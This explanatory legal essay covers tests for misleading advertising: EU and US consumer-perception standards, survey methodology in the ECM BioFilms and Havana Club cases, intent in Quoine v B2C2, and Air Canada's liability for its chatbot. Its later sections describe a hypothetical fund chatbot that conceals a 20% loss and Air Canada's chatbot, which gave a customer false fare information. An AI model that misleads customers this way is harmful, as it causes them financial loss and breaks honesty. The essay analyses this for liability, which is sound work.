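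In *Gut Springenheide and Tusky v Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998), the European Court of Justice told national courts to ask what the statement would lead an average consumer to expect, if that consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The court had applied this standard in earlier cases without commissioning a poll, and it thought that national judges should generally be able to do the same. A judge who has particular difficulty deciding whether a statement misleads may order a survey or an expert report, if national law allows it. The judge must then use national law to decide what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban.

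The Court left the German judges to decide whether the egg label was misleading. Its standard does not settle the question, because a reasonably observant shopper might know that commercial hens eat other things besides grain, but might also think that a company would be unlikely to name its eggs after an ingredient that made up little more than half of the feed.

The judgment went against Germany's more protective tradition. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, a German commentary from the same year, welcomed the Court's attentive consumer and criticized German courts for portraying shoppers as helpless, immature and easily misled by any advertisement. In 2005, the EU adopted the average consumer in its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading and aggressive selling. Under the Directive, a factually correct statement can still be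 misleading if its presentation is likely to deceive this consumer and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. As in America, the standard changes when a trader targets a particular group. The Directive also separately protects people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

One important difference is that the FTC can act for a significant minority of reasonable consumers, while the European test starts from one typical person. If a quarter of egg buyers took "six-grain" to mean "only grain", the FTC could well call the label deceptive, but a European judge might find that the average consumer had understood the label correctly.

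### Compass Banca and cognitive biases

Behavioural economists have spent decades showing that people do not shop as carefully as the European Court's average consumer, and an Italian court eventually asked whether the legal test should reflect this. The case concerned Compass Banca, a lender that offered customers a personal loan together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the Italian competition authority believed that presenting the two together made them look like a single, inseparable offer. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank proposed other commitments, which the authority thought inadequate, and in 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

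Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe a case decided in 2024, in which Italian judges asked the European Court of Justice whether the average consumer should remain *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. The Court had never used that term and did not adopt it. It held that a "reasonably" observant person can have cognitive biases, which may impair her decisions. Advocate General Emiliou, the Court's adviser in the case, had pointed out that consumers who always acted rationally would not need a law to protect them from distortion. However, a very credulous or naive consumer still falls outside the standard.

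The Court then held that the risk of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. A national court must find it "duly established" that, in the particular situation, the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a digest of the judgment, selling the loan and the insurance together was not automatically aggressive or unfair, even if it was likely to create a framing bias. Once an authority has established that a practice is unfair, though, it may order a cooling-off period unless a less burdensome measure would work as well.

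The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) notes that the Court called the bank's practice "framing", a word that usually refers to the bias rather than to anything a seller does. The bank presented the offers side by side, but whether this changed what customers decided is a question of fact, and "duly established" seems to call for evidence on it. If so, a judge can presume what consumers expect when deciding whether a label misleads, but needs evidence to find that a sales technique exploits a bias. The Court did not specify what evidence, and it told national judges to use their own judgment about how the average consumer reacts. Hinrichs and De Hert expect courts in different countries to reach different answers.

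### How shoppers read labels

Davola (2025), in *Towards the “real” consumer*, tested some of the European Court's assumptions on 250 people in Europe recruited through the online labour platform MTurk. He divided them into two groups and showed them labels modelled on decided cases. Since no judges took part, he compared the consumers' answers with the Court's written judgments.

The clearest conflict was over the cosmetics brand Clinique. The Court had held that the name would not make buyers think of a medical product, partly because shops did not present it as one and pharmacies rarely sold it. In Davola's survey, 56% of respondents thought it likely that the product had medical effects, although 61% expected to find it somewhere other than a pharmacy. Where people expected to buy it did not correct the impression the name gave them. However, 79% of respondents were men and the average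 age was 28, so the sample represents cosmetics buyers poorly.

The Court did better with Teekanne's fruit tea. The box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, but the tea contained neither, and the Court held in 2015 that such a box could mislead even if its list of ingredients was accurate. Davola showed people two boxes that both promised fruit, but one also had pictures of fruit and extra claims. Among people who rated the boxes separately, 27% gave the illustrated box the highest possible likelihood of containing fruit, compared with 9% for the plainer box.

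In Davola's survey on the six-grain eggs, 90% of respondents expected the hens' feed to contain cereals, 62.4% expected oilseed meal and 58.8% expected animal protein. Davola concludes that the Court was right to think the label would not mislead, but the Court never said that it wouldn't. His figures are relevant instead to the German appeal court's view that many buyers would expect only the six cereals. At most 37.6% of his respondents could have expected a feed without oilseed meal or animal protein. The label therefore did not mislead most respondents in that way, but the rest could easily be a significant minority. The survey also doesn't show whether people expected 60% cereals or 95%, and one in ten did not expect cereals in a feed labelled "six-grains", which suggests that some were not paying much attention.

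A second study deals with an assumption behind several of the Court's food cases, that shoppers who care about what is in a product will read the list of ingredients. De Jager and Dijkstra (2025), in *What's in it for Consumers*, asked 379 Dutch adults to choose a strawberry yoghurt from a shelf on a computer screen. Participants could pick up a carton and turn it round, and the software recorded which sides they viewed. The list was on the side of the carton, and 67% never looked there. Among people choosing between two cartons, 39% viewed the list for at least a second, compared with 26% of those choosing from five, and a real supermarket may have dozens.

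Nobody in the experiment had to pay for the yoghurt or eat it, so they may have taken less care than usual, though people in a shop are often in a hurry. Davola's results were similar. Some of his respondents saw a béarnaise sauce whose ingredients list did not include eggs, and they still rated the likelihood that it contained eggs at 5 out of 7 on average.

### Judges who speak for the public

These findings don't invalidate the average consumer test, because courts use it to set a standard of care as well as to predict what shoppers do. A court can accept that most shoppers ignore ingredient lists and still hold that those who care what is in a sauce should read them. The European Court had a reason to expect this care, because national rules that protected inattentive shoppers could also keep out foreign goods. In the béarnaise case, it struck down a German requirement to state prominently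 that a sauce was made with vegetable fat instead of the traditional butter.

American law leans further towards prediction. Klass places much of the FTC's work on consumer information among his causal-predictive rules, which target whatever is likely to create false beliefs. The Seventh Circuit likewise said the commissioners were capable of predicting whether a reasonable number of consumers would perceive a claim. Such predictions can be wrong, which gives force to the main objection to the test, that judges and officials present their own reading as the public's. In *Kraft*, for example, the administrative law judge thought reasonable consumers would take the "Class Picture" advertisement to mean that Singles had more calcium than imitation slices, but the commissioners disagreed after watching the same advertisement.

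Defenders of the test reply that surveys cost money. That is a good argument for a district food office dealing with a doubtful egg label, but a weaker one for a national campaign on which Kraft spent some $15 million a year by the FTC's estimate. Online panels have made it cheap to ask a few hundred people a question, but a survey good enough to withstand cross-examination is still not cheap.

Speed is a less convincing reason not to require a survey than it sounds. The cheese advertisements ran from 1985 to 1987, the administrative law judge ruled in 1989, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Halt False Claims, FTC Orders Kraft*, and the appeal ended in July 1992. The FTC did not have to commission a survey, but it still spent time arguing with Kraft about Kraft's own survey. A stronger argument is that a compulsory survey would have given Kraft something else to contest. The court remarked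 that advertisers and the FTC already argued repeatedly over survey methods.

Both sides argued that their approach was predictable for advertisers. Manion said that an advertiser cannot foresee what five commissioners will read into a commercial, but can get some guidance from a survey. The majority answered that Kraft's claims were plain enough for Kraft to have seen them, and that a company already under an FTC order can ask the agency for an advisory opinion on its next advertisement. The majority's argument is stronger for clear claims, since a seller can read its own advertisement as easily as an official can, but Manion's is stronger for doubtful ones. Both urged the FTC to settle on a consistent survey method, and Manion wanted one that advertisers could use before a campaign began. Such a method would help a company like Kraft, which was running surveys anyway, but would do little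 for an egg packer.

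## Surveys of what people believed: ECM BioFilms and Pernod Ricard v. Bacardi

The kind of survey Judge Manion wanted advertisers to be able to rely on is a small experiment. A researcher shows one group the disputed message, shows a similar group something else, and compares what the two groups believe afterwards.

### How researchers build a deception survey

Suppose the fund company prints "This fund has never lost money in a calendar year" in a leaflet, and a regulator wants to know how many readers wrongly conclude that the fund hasn't fallen since.

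The researcher first has to decide whose beliefs matter. Here, they are the beliefs of people who might buy a fund like this after reading a leaflet, so she shouldn't survey professional traders. She finds 400 suitable people and divides them at random into two groups, so that the groups differ only by chance.

One group of 200 reads the leaflet as printed. The other 200 read a control message, which is the same leaflet without the disputed sentence. Some readers will think the fund is doing well whatever the leaflet contains, because they are guessing or assume that nobody advertises a fund that is losing money. The control group shows how common such beliefs are. If the control leaflet also disclosed the fall, the gap between the groups would no longer measure the effect of the disputed sentence alone, because it would include the benefit of the disclosure.

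Both groups then answer the same questions. "Does this leaflet suggest that the fund hasn't lost money this year?" is a leading question because it suggests the answer. "What, if anything, does this leaflet tell you about how the fund has done this year?" is more neutral, and lets people reply that it tells them nothing. Someone then codes the answers by sorting them into categories, preferably under rules written in advance and without knowing which leaflet each person read. "It hasn't gone down" counts as misled and "no idea" doesn't, but "sounds pretty safe" could be coded as either.

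Say that 64 of the 200 people who read the disputed sentence wrongly believe that the fund has not fallen, compared with 20 of the 200 in the control group. The rates are 32% and 10%, so the net deception rate is 22 percentage points. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error shows roughly how different:

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

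Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.7 points either way, and therefore a 95% interval of about 14 to 30 points.

The interval accounts only for chance in which readers were sampled. Bad questions, the wrong population or odd coding can each move the result further. If 50 of the 200 readers had answered "it depends" and the researcher had dropped them, the same 64 people would have made up 43% of her sample instead of 32%.

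### How many people are enough

To find an advertisement misleading, the FTC needs only a significant minority of reasonable consumers to be misled by it. Earlier decisions give a rough idea of how large that minority must be. In *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the Sixth Circuit noted that in a 1973 case about Firestone tyres it had been unwilling to overturn the FTC where an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. In a 2005 case against Telebrands, the FTC considered between 10.5% and 17.3% sufficient.

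A competitor who sues under the Lanham Act must show that an advertisement deceives, or tends to deceive, "a substantial portion of the intended audience". That phrase sets no minimum percentage either. Plaintiffs have lost with survey figures of 18% and roughly 40%, but in both cases the court based its decision on what the words on the product could reasonably mean, not on whether the share was large enough.

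The fund leaflet would count as misleading under the FTC's usual range, since even the bottom of its interval is above 10%. But a 10% threshold means little without a control group. In the fund survey, 10% of the people who hadn't seen the disputed sentence also held the wrong belief.

### What "biodegradable" implied

ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it said made plastic biodegrade faster. From about 2009, it advertised that treated plastic would fully biodegrade in a landfill within nine months to five years. The experts on both sides agreed that this was false, and one put the true figure at 30 to 100 years. ECM also gave plastic manufacturers a logo with a tree and the words "ECM Biodegradable". Manufacturers put this logo or similar claims on millions of products, including grocery bags, straws and shampoo bottles.

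The logo did not mention a time period, but the FTC alleged that shoppers would take it to mean the plastic would break down completely within a reasonably short time. On appeal, ECM did not dispute that such a claim would be false and material, so the remaining question was whether the word "biodegradable" implied it.

The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Appeal Brief* (2015) describes the four surveys its lawyers had, two of which were older industry surveys. In 2006, a telephone survey for the American Plastics Council asked 1,000 people the maximum time a package labelled "biodegradable" should take to decompose, and 60% chose a year or less. In 2010, the research firm Synovate asked 2,000 people online what a reasonable time would be for a "biodegradable" plastic package to decompose in a landfill, and 25% chose less than one year. Experts for both sides agreed that the answer choices had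 nudged people towards short times in the first survey and long times in the second. Both surveys also asked what ought to happen rather than what people expected to happen. The FTC's commissioners did not rely on either.

Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, ran a new survey for the FTC through Google Consumer Surveys, which showed questions to people trying to read something on a website. He used 60 different questions, asked each respondent only one, and collected nearly 29,000 answers. Some people estimated how long a plastic bag, food container or water bottle would take to biodegrade or decompose. Others answered a similar question about the same item with a "biodegradable" label.

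Frederick left out answers that did not give a number and a unit of time. ECM complained that this biased the results, so the commissioners recalculated them, counting every unclear answer as more than five years. The table gives the recalculated shares of respondents who expected the plastic to break down within five years, alongside the differences that Frederick reported in the FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Supplemental Brief Responding to Issues Raised by the Commission*.

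| Item | No label | With label | Difference | Frederick's original difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 21% | 41% | 20 points | 32 points |
| Food container | 16% | 44% | 28 points | 35 points |
| Water bottle | 13% | 44–49% | 31–36 points | 49–58 points |

The choice of coding rule changed the bag's result by 12 points, which is probably more than the sampling error. With about 480 answers per question, roughly the average, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about six points.

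ECM's expert, the marketing professor David Stewart, surveyed 400 people by landline telephone and asked how long they thought something biodegradable would take to decompose or decay. The share who said five years or less depended on how the replies were counted. Frederick found 217 replies that gave a usable time, and 138 of those were five years or less, which was 64% of the usable replies and 35% of the whole sample. The commissioners counted 119, or 30% of the sample, while Stewart's own calculation gave 23%.

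The administrative law judge who first heard the case drew yet another result from Stewart's survey. According to Kelley Drye's *Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim*, a law firm's summary of his 2015 decision, he found that no respondent understood the word to mean complete breakdown into natural elements within a year. But Stewart's question did not ask about complete breakdown, so it is not surprising that nobody volunteered that definition. The judge also consulted dictionaries, which gave no time frame, and ruled for ECM on the unqualified word "biodegradable".

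The commissioners reversed him later that year. They found that the word implied complete breakdown within five years, relying on the recalculated version of Frederick's survey and on Stewart's 23%. ECM objected that the case had concerned breakdown within one year, the period in the FTC's published guidance. The Sixth Circuit replied that the agency's lawyers had said before, during and after the trial that they meant close to a year, or at least within five years.

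ECM's best argument was that people who expected plastic to break down completely within five years were not reasonable consumers, since hardly anything biodegrades that fast in a landfill. The court answered that a belief can be reasonable without being scientifically correct, and quoted an earlier decision that called the public's impression "the only true measure of deceptiveness". This seems right, because otherwise a seller could freely exploit any mistake a scientist would not make. The court added that plastic manufacturers had believed the five-year figure too, but this is less persuasive because ECM had told them "five years" outright, while shoppers had to infer it from the single word "biodegradable".

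### Were the surveys any good?

The appeal judges gave great weight to the commissioners' view of Frederick's methods and did not examine the methods closely themselves. They said any flaws were immaterial because Stewart's survey was sufficient on its own.

Stewart's survey, however, is the weaker of the two. It had no control group, and it asked about "something" biodegradable, which could be a banana skin. In Frederick's survey, 21% of people expected an unlabelled plastic bag to break down within five years, so Stewart's 23% for biodegradable things in general is very weak evidence of what the label added. The main value of Stewart's survey was that ECM could hardly attack its own expert's work.

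The administrative law judge objected that Frederick's survey interrupted people. They had to answer the question or pay before they could see the page they wanted, and some presumably typed anything to get past it. The FTC's lawyers answered with evidence that the survey tool reached a normal cross-section of the public. When the Pew Research Center compared 43 results from the tool with those from its own telephone survey, the median difference was three percentage points. The tool had also tied for second place among 23 pollsters in predicting the 2012 presidential election. The judge thought that choosing a candidate was nothing like explaining a word, and he had a point, because people in a representative sample may still have given plastic no thought. But careless answers should be about as common among people who saw the label as among those who didn't, so they would tend to shrink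 the difference between the groups.

Telephone surveys have their own problems with realism. Stewart's callers made more than 17,000 calls and spoke to over 4,000 people to find 400 who would do an interview that averaged twelve minutes. Of those 400, 58% were 50 or older, compared with 40% of Americans aged 15 and over.

A more serious difficulty is that Frederick's questions about the bag and the container drew people's attention to the label by telling them that the item "bears the symbol 'ECM biodegradable'". He had also tried versions with only a picture of the labelled item, in which many people could not read the small print on the logo. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen, who later dissented in part, asked why the label's effect seemed so small, and the FTC's lawyers replied that she was looking at those versions. People's inability to read the print is a good reason to leave those versions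 out of a study of what "biodegradable" means, but a weaker reason to leave them out of an estimate of how many shoppers the logo misled, because shoppers also overlook small logos.

A question's wording can bias people's answers even when nobody intends it to. Frederick found that people gave shorter estimates when asked how many months something takes to biodegrade rather than how many years, and when asked how long it "should" take rather than how long it "would". Mentioning a landfill or replacing "biodegradation" with "decomposition" made little difference. A control group deals with much of this problem, since a slanted question affects both groups. It does not help when only the test group's question is slanted, for example because only that group hears the product's name.

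The administrative law judge suspected that Frederick had chosen a cheap method because his fee was a flat $40,000 and he could keep whatever he did not spend. The FTC's lawyers called this insulting and pointed out that he had cleared about $32,000 for 300 to 400 hours of work, while Stewart charged $750 an hour. Neither arrangement makes an expert neutral, and a company can also commission several surveys and bring only the best one to court. The most useful safeguard in this case was access to the raw answers. Frederick could recode Stewart's data and the commissioners could recode Frederick's, and the finding held even under the least favourable coding of both surveys.

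Frederick spent roughly $8,000 in total on the Google tool and research assistants, which is not much for nearly 29,000 answers. Arguing over the survey afterwards cost more, because it took up part of a three-week trial and then two appeals.

### Havana Club

The Arechabala family made Havana Club rum in Cuba until the government seized their business in 1960. The French company Pernod Ricard later entered a joint venture that sells Cuban rum under the same name, but the American trade embargo keeps that rum out of the United States. Its rival Bacardi bought the family's remaining rights in 1997. In 2006, Bacardi began selling Florida customers a Havana Club rum that it made in Puerto Rico from the family's recipe.

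Pernod's American subsidiary sued under the Lanham Act, arguing that the name would make people think the rum came from Cuba. In its survey, about 18% of people who looked at the bottle thought the rum came from Cuba or contained Cuban ingredients. Bacardi offered no evidence to rebut the survey.

Bacardi wanted drinkers to think of Cuba. In the District of Delaware's *Pernod Ricard USA LLC v. Bacardi U.S.A. Inc* (2010), the trial judge quoted documents in which the company gave the project priority because of Americans' "recent, strong interest in Cuban products". Bacardi meant the design to evoke the nightlife of Havana before the revolution. But it planned to tell drinkers that the rum had a Cuban heritage, which was true, so the documents do not show that it wanted anyone to believe the rum was made in Cuba.

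The front of the bottle said "Puerto Rican Rum" in prominent capitals, and the back said that Bacardi's rum was "distilled and crafted in Puerto Rico". The trial judge decided that these words were clear and truthful and did not consider the survey. Pernod appealed only that point.

Ordinarily, a survey would have been the right evidence for Pernod to offer. Under the Lanham Act, courts presume that an unambiguously and literally false advertisement deceives people. If the advertisement is literally true or ambiguous, the plaintiff has to prove that it deceives people or tends to, and a survey is the standard way to do so. Pernod quoted an earlier edition of the manual on scientific evidence that American federal judges use, which says that the question "virtually demands survey research". The current edition still has a chapter on surveys, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman's *Reference Guide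 on Survey Research* (2025).

In *Pernod Ricard USA, LLC v. Bacardi U.S.A., Inc.* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld the decision to disregard the survey. It reasoned that words must have some commonly accepted meaning, and that language can be so plain that there is nothing for a survey to prove. The name "Havana Club" on its own might mislead, and in 1997 a trademark tribunal had refused to register Bacardi names such as "Old Havana" for that reason. But a court in a false advertising case has to read the whole label, and no reasonable person could read this one and still be mistaken about where the rum came from.

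The court cited a case about Swiss Army knives marked "Made in China". Roughly 40% of the relevant public believed that a Swiss Army knife came from Switzerland, but the plaintiff lost because the name was not a statement of geographic origin. The court also adopted an argument from *Mead Johnson v. Abbott*, a Seventh Circuit case about the slogan "1st Choice of Doctors". The argument was that if every true statement that some people misunderstand counted as misleading, sellers would have to withdraw statements that help many other people choose better products.

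The judges did not mean to protect every accurate label. They left open what would happen if the true origin appeared only in fine print, and distinguished an earlier case that had stopped sales of "Loch-A-Moor" whiskey although small print disclosed that it was domestic. They also expected cases like Bacardi's to be rare, and warned judges against assuming that their own reading was the only reasonable one. JLCom Publishing's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012) nevertheless described the ruling as a new battleground, because it gave defendants a way to keep a damaging survey from being considered.

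The law professor Rebecca Tushnet had argued that courts should be more willing to use common sense to find an advertisement deceptive without a survey. The Third Circuit cited her and concluded that courts should be equally willing to use common sense to find that an advertisement is not deceptive. Tushnet noted the citation in her blog post on the ruling, *Third Circuit finds Havana Club label not misleading as matter of law* (2011). The two uses are not really equivalent, because a judge who finds deception without a survey is making up for missing evidence, whereas the judge in Bacardi's case had survey evidence and set it aside.

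### When belief and plain words disagree

In *ECM*, survey results helped determine what a reasonable consumer would understand, whereas the court in *Pernod* decided that question first and then treated the survey as irrelevant. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach in *ECM*, the 18% in the *Pernod* survey would probably have counted as a significant minority. ECM, in turn, could have argued under the Third Circuit's approach in *Pernod* that "biodegradable" plainly describes a process and sets no deadline, which is roughly what the administrative law judge in its case held.

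The cases differ partly because Bacardi's bottle stated the fact that people got wrong, while ECM's logo did not. The FTC's order allows ECM to use the word "biodegradable" if it clearly states how fast and how far the plastic breaks down, so the agency also accepts that plain words can correct a false impression. The Sixth Circuit was also deferring to the agency's findings of fact, while the Third Circuit treated the clarity of the label as a question of law and decided it for itself.

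These differences do not remove the conflict, as another of ECM's claims shows. In 2012, the company added a note to its logo saying that the plastic would biodegrade "in some period greater than a year". Taken literally, this rules out one year. Yet 24% of the people in Stewart's survey inferred that the plastic would biodegrade in one year, apparently because they remembered the figure. The FTC's commissioners found the note deceptive, citing the surveys in support, and ECM did not appeal this finding. A judge following *Pernod* might have said that these people had misread a plain sentence, though the note was vaguer than Bacardi's label because it did not say how much longer than a year the plastic would take.

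Klass's distinction between interpreting words and predicting their effects helps explain the disagreement. The Third Circuit was interpreting a label, and a label's meaning doesn't change because a minority of readers misinterpret it. The FTC was trying to prevent false beliefs, and one held by a quarter of the audience is worth preventing, whoever is to blame for it.

The Third Circuit's result is easier to defend than its reason for ignoring the survey. A court can sensibly hold that a seller who prominently states the truth has done enough, even if 18% of people still get it wrong. But that is a judgment about how much misunderstanding the law should tolerate, and a judge can make it better after seeing the survey results. The court itself accepted that surveys can reveal ambiguities a judge has missed, which they can't do if the judge settles the meaning before considering them. A control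 bottle with the same label and a different brand name would have shown how many of the 18% got the wrong idea from the words "Havana Club".

Both approaches would allow the survey of the fund leaflet, because nothing in the leaflet discloses that the fund is young or has fallen. If the company added "Launched last year. Down 20% since January" in large type and the net deception rate still came out at 22 points, the FTC could still argue that a significant minority of readers was misled, but a court that followed *Pernod* could dismiss the claim without considering the survey.

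## Whose intent counts when a program acts: Quoine v B2C2

A survey of readers works the same way whoever wrote the message, but an intent test requires a court to decide whose state of mind counts when a program acts with nobody directing it. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades. The case concerned contractual mistake, not deception, and nobody claimed that either company had made a misleading statement. But the defence depended on whether one trader knew about another's error, so the judges had to work out what it means for a company that trades through a program to know something.

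### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users swapped cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, continually posting offers to buy and sell so that other users would always find someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program based these offers on prices from other exchanges. B2C2 also made markets on the exchange, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

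Boonen's software calculated its prices from the 20 best offers already on the exchange. Without suitable offers, it would stop, so Boonen wrote in a fallback, or "deep", price. For sales of ether, he first set this price very high, then cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and later to 10. The market rate at the time of the trades was about 0.04.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter Program to match, so the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped posting offers. Quoine got no warning because the setting that triggered warnings was off. Over the next six days, other users accepted most of the remaining offers. Late on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty list of offers that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the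 best price available, which by then was Boonen's fallback price.

In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. They did not have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing Quoine's terms, which described a filled order as irreversible.

### What the programmer knew

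Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a fundamental error by only one party to a contract. In Singapore, the contract is void if the other party actually knew of a mistake about one of its terms. If the other party only ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside under its equitable powers, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

Four of the five judges rejected the defence, holding that the customers had not been mistaken about a term. Both programs had done what their designers told them to do, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down. The majority then supposed, for the sake of argument, that this was a mistake about a term, and asked whether B2C2 had known about it.

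Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Two academics, Low and Mik, had pointed out that this could prevent the doctrine of unilateral mistake from applying to anyone who trades by program. They also thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as knowing about a mistake that someone else would make later.

The majority decided to look at the programmer's state of mind anyway. B2C2's software was *deterministic*: the same input always produced the same output. It could not develop responses of its own, so Boonen had in a sense already decided what it would do. The trial judge had compared this with a kitchen blender. The knowledge that matters is that of the person who made the trading software work as it did, just as with a blender it is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on.

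The court therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote in the price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Knowledge of the general type of mistake would have been enough, even if he had not foreseen the forgotten password change. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judge also found that Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might happen. The judge called the pricing opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

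The majority also held that the relevant period runs from when the program is written until it makes the contract. Someone who learns of a mistake during that period and leaves the program running to profit from it is in no better legal position than someone who planned to exploit such a mistake from the start.

### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but would have let Quoine undo the trades under the court's equitable powers.

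His main objection was that the majority's test left out the state of the market on the night of the trades. When two people bargain face to face, a court asks what each knew in the circumstances at the time. Boonen had finished setting his prices by June 2016, ten months before the trades. To win, Quoine would have had to show that Boonen foresaw the events of that night, or that he believed nobody could ever accept his price except by mistake. The first is impossible, and the second is very hard to prove against a programmer who hadn't thought about it.

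Mance would have asked what Boonen, or any reasonable trader in his position, would have thought if he had known what was happening. The evidence on this was unusually good, because Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought the email came too late to matter and, if anything, showed that Boonen was surprised and had not planned to exploit a breakdown. Mance thought it proved that a human who saw the trades would have recognised the error at once. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he did not think that people who use them agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

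The majority thought this hypothetical was artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without human review and could have bargained for a right to check unusual trades. Mance replied that people could also have dealt with many other misfortunes by contract, yet the common law had still developed rules on mistake and misrepresentation. He added that contract law usually depends on what people must reasonably have understood, whatever they privately thought.

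Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, but his test would be harder to apply to less extreme ones. Everybody would see a price 250 times the market rate as a sign of a breakdown, but reasonable traders could disagree about a price three times the market rate, and would not learn who was right until a court ruled. By the time Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance would have protected outsiders who had acquired rights in the meantime, but nobody in the case relied on such rights.

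Mance's reasonable trader also differs from the reasonable consumer in *Kraft*, because the trader stands in for the party whose program acted rather than for the person who hears a statement. For the chatbot that tells a customer "This fund has never lost money in a calendar year", Mance would ask what a human employee would have known if she had given the same answer while looking at the price chart. She would have known that the answer hid a 20% fall. The majority would ask what the chatbot's programmer knew, and that question may have no useful answer.

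### When nobody wrote the output

A language model starts as a network of billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the model's answers score well against examples or ratings. The developer chooses the data, the scoring and much else, but doesn't write the answers. If the fund chatbot leaves out the fall, no line of code makes it do that. The majority in *Quoine* asked why the programmer had made the program produce a particular output. Boonen could explain in court why he had changed 50 to 10, but a chatbot's developer may not know about the sentence on the fund until a customer sues.

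The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when a company contracts through non-deterministic AI and no human takes part at the time. The randomness emphasised in the title is probably the smaller problem. Engineers can switch off the random element in many language models, so that the same question gets the same answer, but nobody will have written or predicted that answer. The majority's reasoning depends on a person having chosen the rule that led to the output. Boonen's software was deterministic and followed rules a person had chosen, but a program can be deterministic without following such rules. The trial judge had allowed for a different approach, saying that the law would develop further for cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

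The model also has no single programmer. One team gathers the training data, contractors rate the answers, another team tunes the model, and the deployer writes standing instructions for its own website. Perhaps none of them has heard of the fund. Combining what each of them knew would raise the disputed question of whether a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

Parts of the majority's approach still work. A manager at the fund company who instructs the chatbot in writing to steer customers away from this year's results is much like a programmer who sets a price to exploit mistakes. The rule about later knowledge may be even more useful. Once customers have complained that the chatbot hides the fall, managers who keep it running because sales are good know what it is doing. Kraft's executives made a similar choice when they kept their cheese advertisements unchanged. But this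 rule does not help customers who bought before the first complaint.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A claim that does not require dishonesty avoids most of these difficulties. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot's state of mind was never an issue.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the week and spent months asking for a refund. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted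 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. None of these elements concerns what anyone at Air Canada believed. A company that sells flights has a duty to take reasonable care over what it tells customers, and the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another.

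Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

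The airline did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision would have been the same for a language model or a menu of scripted replies. This is a practical advantage for customers, since someone with a screenshot and a C$650 loss cannot pay an expert to examine a model. If Moffatt had needed to prove fraud, the claim would almost certainly have failed. The airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading about three months after Moffatt bought the tickets, and nothing in the evidence showed that anyone there had known about the error earlier.

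The weak point of the decision is its treatment of negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not say what it should have done. He relied mostly on the answer being wrong and Air Canada having no good explanation. In its commentary on this case and a German one, DLA Piper (2026) suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable in effect for what their website chatbots say, although neither decision came from a high-level court. Under a genuine negligence test, an airline might win if it had checked 10,000 of its chatbot's answers about fares and corrected the one mistake it found, and the chatbot then made a new one. The customer would then bear the loss.

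### The UK taskforce's statement

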